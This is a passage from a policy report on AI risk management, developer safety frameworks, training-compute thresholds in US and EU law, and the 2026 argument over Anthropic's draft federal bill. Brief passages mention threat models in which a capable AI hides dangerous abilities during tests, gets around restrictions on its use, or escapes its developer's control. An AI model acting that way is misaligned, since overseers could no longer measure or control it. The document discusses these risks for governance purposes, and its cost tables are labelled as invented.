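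Measures that prevent ordinary accidents sometimes also protect against catastrophe. If a shelving company's agent can spend without limit, it might buy $30,000 worth of wire by mistake, and it might also pay for the computers that a runaway system needs. A spending limit that the agent cannot change protects against both. The injury studies offer a little support too. In Levine and colleagues' study, injury costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries. If both estimates are right, the average injury cost about 18% less, so inspections probably prevented more than minor cuts and bruises. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found that the gains from certification were larger where operations were complex and closely linked, so that one failure could quickly lead to another.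 Such conditions also make large accidents more likely.

But many measures that prevent common accidents don't prevent rare ones. Gloves and handrails reduce a factory's injury rate without making its boiler less likely to explode. Similarly, a company could eliminate most of its AI incidents by correcting wrong answers and protecting customers' data, and still be just as exposed to an agent that pursues a bad goal.

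Unlike a boiler, a runaway AI system would also resist the precautions. Pye Tait notes that Cyber Essentials protects against common attacks but not against targeted attacks by advanced attackers. A highly capable AI system would be closer to the advanced attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that such a system might hide dangerous abilities during tests or get around restrictions on its use. The paper also notes that aviation and other industries became safer by learning from accidents, which is not possible if the first accident is irreversible.

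Evidence from other fields suggests that risk management systems moderately reduce the chance that something goes wrong at a company, perhaps by 10% to 20%, and that specific technical controls could reduce it more. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could contain the failure afterwards. The reduction is still worthwhile for a deployer, but for a mid-tier developer, a general management system is a poor substitute for testing its models and deciding whether to release them.

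### What companies do now

A risk management system can help only with risks that the company has identified, and few of the world's largest companies mention a runaway system. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest, plus or minus eight percentage points, acknowledged no AI risk. Among the 100 largest, the figure was 32%. Of the 1,000 largest, 18.5% acknowledged discrimination, the risk acknowledged most often, and only 0.2% acknowledged misalignment.

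The 0.2% comes from two companies, both of which were among the 100 largest and develop general-purpose models. None of the 100 companies that the researchers drew at random from the next 900 mentioned misalignment, although as many as 2.9% of all 1,000 could have done so. The number of companies that acknowledged a risk had no clear relationship with how severe the experts in the Delphi study considered it.

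These are all very large companies, and what they disclose is only a rough guide to what they do. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some precautions but rarely explained which risk each one addressed. Saeri's team looked for harms that AI might cause, so the study doesn't necessarily contradict Thomson Reuters' finding that, in 2025, 72% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index told investors about one or more material risks from AI. Companies use those filings mainly to warn investors about legal and competitive threats to themselves, such as a rival with better AI.

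Other data suggest that companies adopt committees more readily than practical controls. Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice* summarises a 2025 collection of company disclosures in which 40% of companies reported that their board or a committee oversaw AI. Only 12.4% had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% had a formal register of their models. A company without a register may not know how many agents it has or who can switch them off.

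Much less is known about small companies. Ohio State University's survey on responsible AI covered mostly very large firms, as did most of the other surveys. The best indication comes from Cyber Essentials, a cybersecurity certification that is cheaper and simpler than an AI management system and much older. Pye Tait reports the share of British businesses that had a certificate in 2022–23.

| Size of business | Share with Cyber Essentials |
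|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | 0.2% |
| 10 to 49 staff | 3.8% |
| 50 to 249 staff | 12.6% |
| 250 staff or more | 30.8% |

At these rates, the shelving company would have about a one in eight chance of being certified, and a dental practice with eight staff a one in 500 chance. The NCSC believes that small organisations typically lack the knowledge, resources or motivation to improve their security. Small companies are probably even less likely to adopt AI risk management than to get certified, although many of them have little that an agent could damage.

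### How developers' frameworks compare

Stelling and her colleagues, then at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A developer that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

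The highest score went to a frontier developer and the lowest to a mid-tier one, but two scores are too few to show that mid-tier developers do worse in general. The low median shows that frontier developers did not do well either. Most companies scored 0% for having a senior executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75%, while Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, the same as Microsoft. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

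The most important finding about loss of control is that precautions against it were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Developers typically described research they hoped to do where their frameworks should have specified safeguards. A mid-tier developer that copied the leaders' frameworks would therefore improve its governance quite a lot but would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of its systems.

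The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company's practices may be better or worse than its framework. The scores also date from 2025, and companies often revise their frameworks, sometimes weakening them. The *International AI Safety Report* lists no frameworks from the Chinese companies behind most of the strongest open-weight models. But seventeen Chinese companies made safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024, and Z.AI's staff have since helped write procedures for open-weight models.

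### The charge of paper compliance

Critics can argue that risk management systems produce documents and not safety. A company may want a certificate for reasons unrelated to preventing harm, such as to win a contract or to help its defence in court. Colorado's original AI law, which the state replaced in 2026, allowed companies to cite NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence. In Pye Tait's survey, the most common main reason for first obtaining Cyber Essentials was that government contracts required it.

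Many companies admit that their people don't follow their AI policies consistently. The American Arbitration Association surveyed 500 senior legal and executive leaders in the United States and Canada, all at organisations with yearly revenues of at least $100 million (*Building AI Governance Discipline Before You Need It*). Its article *The AI Governance Gap* reports that 87% of the organisations had formal AI principles or policies, but only 22% said these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% described good structures that people followed inconsistently. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study which found that AI developers had also kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

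Paperwork can even increase the risk of harm if managers trust it. The shelving company's directors might approve a bigger budget for the agent because the agent passed its audit, although the auditor only confirmed that a policy on spending limits exists.

However, formal requirements can change what people do even when many companies comply reluctantly. The best evidence is the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001, which seems to have reduced injuries by about a fifth, even though it certifies procedures and companies adopt it to please customers. The British emissions law only required companies to disclose their emissions in an annual report, and emissions fell.

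In both cases, however, outsiders could measure the results, because injured workers file claims and independent verifiers check what power stations emit. If a company's safety procedures existed only on paper, injuries would eventually reveal it. But an AI risk management system that does nothing about runaway agents may produce no visible failures for years, so neither the company nor its customers would find out that it doesn't work.

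Testing can partly make up for this. When Marl International, a British lighting manufacturer with 50 to 249 staff, moved from Cyber Essentials to Cyber Essentials Plus, the outside assessment revealed faults that the company could then fix, its IT manager told Pye Tait. An auditor could similarly test an AI agent by trying to get it to place a $10,000 order without approval, or by asking the manager to switch it off on a Sunday night. The law can also make developers' written promises partly enforceable. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. This law gives the companies it covers a reason to promise less, and it does not cover most mid-tier developers.

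## Is effort better spent on the leading developers?

A government or charity with a million dollars to reduce catastrophic risk could spend it at a frontier developer, a mid-tier developer or a hundred deployers. The best choice depends on how much risk each poses and what share of that risk the money would remove. This comparison uses the invented risk figures from the earlier calculation, and the effects of the spending are also invented.

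| Where the million goes | Effect | Yearly risk removed | Expected saving if a catastrophe costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier developer | Cuts its risk by 1% | 0.005 points | $5 million |
| One mid-tier developer | Cuts its risk by 5% | 0.0025 points | $2.5 million |
| 100 deployers, $10,000 each | Halves the risk of each | 0.00005 points | $50,000 |

The same money prevents twice as much expected catastrophic harm at the frontier developer as at the mid-tier developer, and 100 times as much as at the deployers. A million dollars spent on the deployers prevents only $50,000 of this harm, so the spending would have to be justified mainly by the ordinary accidents it prevents.

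Fairly small changes in these estimates would put the mid-tier developer first. It would be enough if the $1 million cut that developer's risk by more than 10%, or cut the frontier developer's by less than 0.5%. Deployers are much further behind. Spending on them would reduce risk as much as spending on the frontier developer if each deployer had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe instead of one in 100 million, or if the same precautions cost $100 per company instead of $10,000.

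Choosing the right deployers could matter even more. If nearly all the deployers' risk came from ten companies that let AI agents run something like a power grid, halving the risk at one of them would remove 0.005 points, as much as the whole million does at the frontier developer.

The comparison between leading developers and smaller companies applies only to money and time that somebody could spend on either. If a dental practice decides not to spend $500 on securing its chatbot, it won't give the $500 to alignment researchers instead. But regulators, auditors, researchers and charities have to choose how much of their time and money to spend on each group.

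### Cheap first steps and safer defaults

The best argument for helping smaller companies is that the leaders already spend heavily on safety, so the cheapest improvements there may be gone. Suppose each doubling of a developer's safety budget cuts its risk by 10%. If a frontier developer spends $100 million a year, another $1 million cuts its risk by about 0.15%, or 0.0008 points. For a mid-tier developer that spends $1 million, the same amount would double its budget and cut its risk by 10%, or 0.005 points, which is over six times the frontier developer's reduction. The frontier developer has ten times the risk, so it would be the better choice if the mid-tier developer already spent more than about $10 million.

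The leading developers can still make simple improvements. OpenAI might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by acting on its monitoring alert in June. Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented the PyPI incident by checking an internet connection. These companies seem to have lacked attention more than money. A charity can't easily fix that with funding, but a law might force them to be more attentive.

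A leader can also make a change that reaches all its customers at once. Suppose a frontier developer supplies half of the 100,000 deployers and limits its agents' spending by default, which cuts each customer's risk by 10%. That removes 0.005 points, 100 times as much as halving the risk at 100 deployers.

A failure at a leading developer can spread just as widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that one attack on a widely used model could make systems malfunction throughout the economy. A developer might also spread the problem through its own work by using a misaligned model to train other models or watch for intruders. They add that users may be harmed by a dangerous tendency that arose in training but can seldom detect it.

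However, customers can switch off a developer's defaults, and the developer may not know which customers run power grids. OpenAI's defaults also don't apply to a company that runs a Kimi model on its own server. That company has to rely on the defaults set by Moonshot, which develops Kimi.

### Which companies the laws cover

Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on the leading developers, which they usually identify by the number of calculations a company used to train a model, sometimes together with its revenue. Maldonado compares the American and European thresholds in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Two entries in this table are only proposals: the Great American AI Act, a draft from the US House of Representatives, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the company's suggestions to governments.

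| Law or proposal | Training calculations | Revenue or spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for the strictest rules | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California since March 2026 | As in California | Similar to California's |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Similar to California's |
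| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | More than 10^26 | $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, undergo audits twice a year |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | More than 10^25 | $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion spent on AI research and development | Test models, hire outside evaluators, publish risk reports every six months, maintain security |

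The American laws also set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than a million deaths or $100 billion. California's law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it is relevant to many accidents far less severe than a runaway system taking over.

In the three states, a company that trains a large enough model but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties, though in California it must still report critical safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the federal draft would relieve smaller companies further because it adds a revenue threshold to the basic definition of a frontier developer. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), expects the draft's duties to affect only a relatively small number of leading developers. Its whistleblower protections, however, would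 cover the whole industry, as *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* points out. An employee of a mid-tier developer could report a dangerous model even if the company had no duty to publish a safety framework.

The EU's rules have no revenue threshold, so they can apply to a small developer. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 calculations to train can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so does not pose a systemic risk. The AI Act also eases some duties for small and medium-sized companies without removing them. These companies, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover, can use simpler documentation for high-risk systems and face lower maximum fines for many violations. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending several of these reliefs to "small mid-caps", which are too large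 for this category but have fewer than 750 staff.

The American laws probably change the leading developers' behaviour less than their length suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. The law still makes it harder for these companies to abandon their precautions later. The same requirements would change more at a mid-tier developer with no safety framework, but such companies are usually exempt.

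The laws may still help indirectly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California wanted to gather evidence about AI risks to improve later policies. It lists which companies to cover among the decisions the state still has to make in applying the law. If incident reports come only from large developers, California will learn little about failures at smaller companies.

### Why a fixed computing threshold goes out of date

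When the US government first used the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had passed it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more on training, a threshold meant for a handful of models soon covers many ordinary ones. A revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the strictest rules, but more companies will pass that too as the industry grows.

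Better training methods also keep some highly capable models below the threshold. If they cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Soon after that, it would fall below even the EU's threshold while being just as dangerous.

Kimi K2.5 may already be an example. If Epoch AI's rather uncertain estimates are right, it is below both California's threshold and the EU's, while the almost equally capable GPT-5 is above the EU's.

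Distilled models can also stay below the threshold. New York's law originally covered them, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage, along with a requirement that training cost at least $100 million. Reasoning models are another problem for the threshold because they do much of their calculation when answering a question rather than during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 calculations.

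Even counting the calculations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should include failed training runs, or the work of generating artificial training data. If one model produces a better design for the next, it is also unclear whether some of the first model's calculations count toward the second's total. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the limit.

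Maldonado wants CAISI to define frontier models by their dangerous abilities and keep the definition up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a company would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding them would bring it under the law. This problem is serious if the developer does the testing, but much less serious if a government institute does it. LawAI, a research organisation, defends computing thresholds as a first filter and recommends combining them with capability tests, exemptions and lighter duties for some developers. That is probably the most practical option, though if the first filter excluded Kimi K2.5, the model would never undergo the capability tests.

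### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the law on how much a company spends. Their example rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They compare this to banking, where regulators supervise the bank because one bad decision can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine does not usually become more dangerous after the manufacturer ships it, so regulators can approve each medicine separately.

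A rule like this would cover everything a large developer does. It would include o1-mini, however little computation its training took, and a hundred small models working together. It would also cover failures that have little to do with any particular model, such as letting a spy steal a training method, hiring someone who sabotages safety systems, or quietly abolishing an internal safety committee. The 2026 break-ins strengthen the case for such a rule, because they happened during testing and monitoring inside the developers' own operations. Lawmakers would rarely have to update the rule, since the list of companies that spend a billion dollars changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

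The rule would deliberately exempt most mid-tier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare start-ups the paperwork and save regulators' scarce expertise for the companies that matter most. They estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems. Targeting so few companies makes sense for the risk of a runaway system, which is most likely to appear first at the frontier, but much less sense for misuse of open-weight models. A developer that matches a leader with far less computation may also spend far less than a billion dollars, and so remain exempt.

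### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

These questions became a public fight in October 2026. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

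Independent evaluators would examine developers' models and report any such risk to the US Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only the department could then suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court in Washington. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

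David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would cover too many companies. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because its threshold is 10^25 calculations. On November 30, he added that leading models use about 100 times that many, and that richer laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

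Sacks is right about the gap in computation, since Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the proposed threshold of 10^25 calculations. But Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that also have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion on AI research and development. A bill with that condition would cover a start-up only after it had become a very large business. Without the condition, Sacks's charge would be much stronger, because a young company with little revenue could pass the threshold by renting computers.

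Many advocates of AI safety made the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July by two members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and developers would pay them, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit. A court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but it would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, failed containment and automated AI research.

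Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company would revise the parts of its draft bill that override state laws. In the same reply, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also defended the courts' role as a safeguard against abuse. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered that some AI failures are irreversible, so the government must be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards.

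The draft would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If a federal law covered only the largest developers and also prevented states from regulating the others, mid-tier developers could have fewer duties than they do now.

### Burden on small companies, and the gap that exemptions leave

Some compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the company. Suppose that a safety framework, audits and reports cost $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, one with $500 million would spend 1%, and one with $20 million would spend 25%. Rules that impose such costs could push small developers out of the market and leave the leaders with fewer competitors. Anthropic would benefit, so it is reasonable to examine its proposals with suspicion. But Kahn (2026) argues in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's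 Dario Amodei* that licensing does not necessarily let the biggest companies capture their regulator, and that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

Rules for deployers could be even more wasteful, because there are so many deployers. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, the bill might have required both from a company that advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. If 100,000 deployers each spent $10,000 on compliance, the total would be $1 billion, and none of that work would make a runaway system less likely.

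Exemptions also have drawbacks. If only the leading developers have to slow down for tests, the others will catch up sooner, and a mid-tier developer can publish a model as capable as the frontier models of a few months earlier without any of the checks the leaders had to make. Anthropic defended the exemptions in California's law by arguing that small companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is true of most small companies, but not of the few that publish the strongest open-weight models.

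A narrower duty could close much of this gap at low cost. Lawmakers could require any developer, whatever its revenue, to test a highly capable model with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights. A government institute could do the testing, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, so the main burden on a small developer would be delay. Deployers could have a duty only when they give an agent control of a system like a power grid. The extra requirements might then apply to a few dozen developers and some operators of vital systems, instead of 100,000 ordinary companies.

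Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and American lawmakers could not stop them from publishing weights in China. The testing duty would therefore do far more good if China adopted it too.
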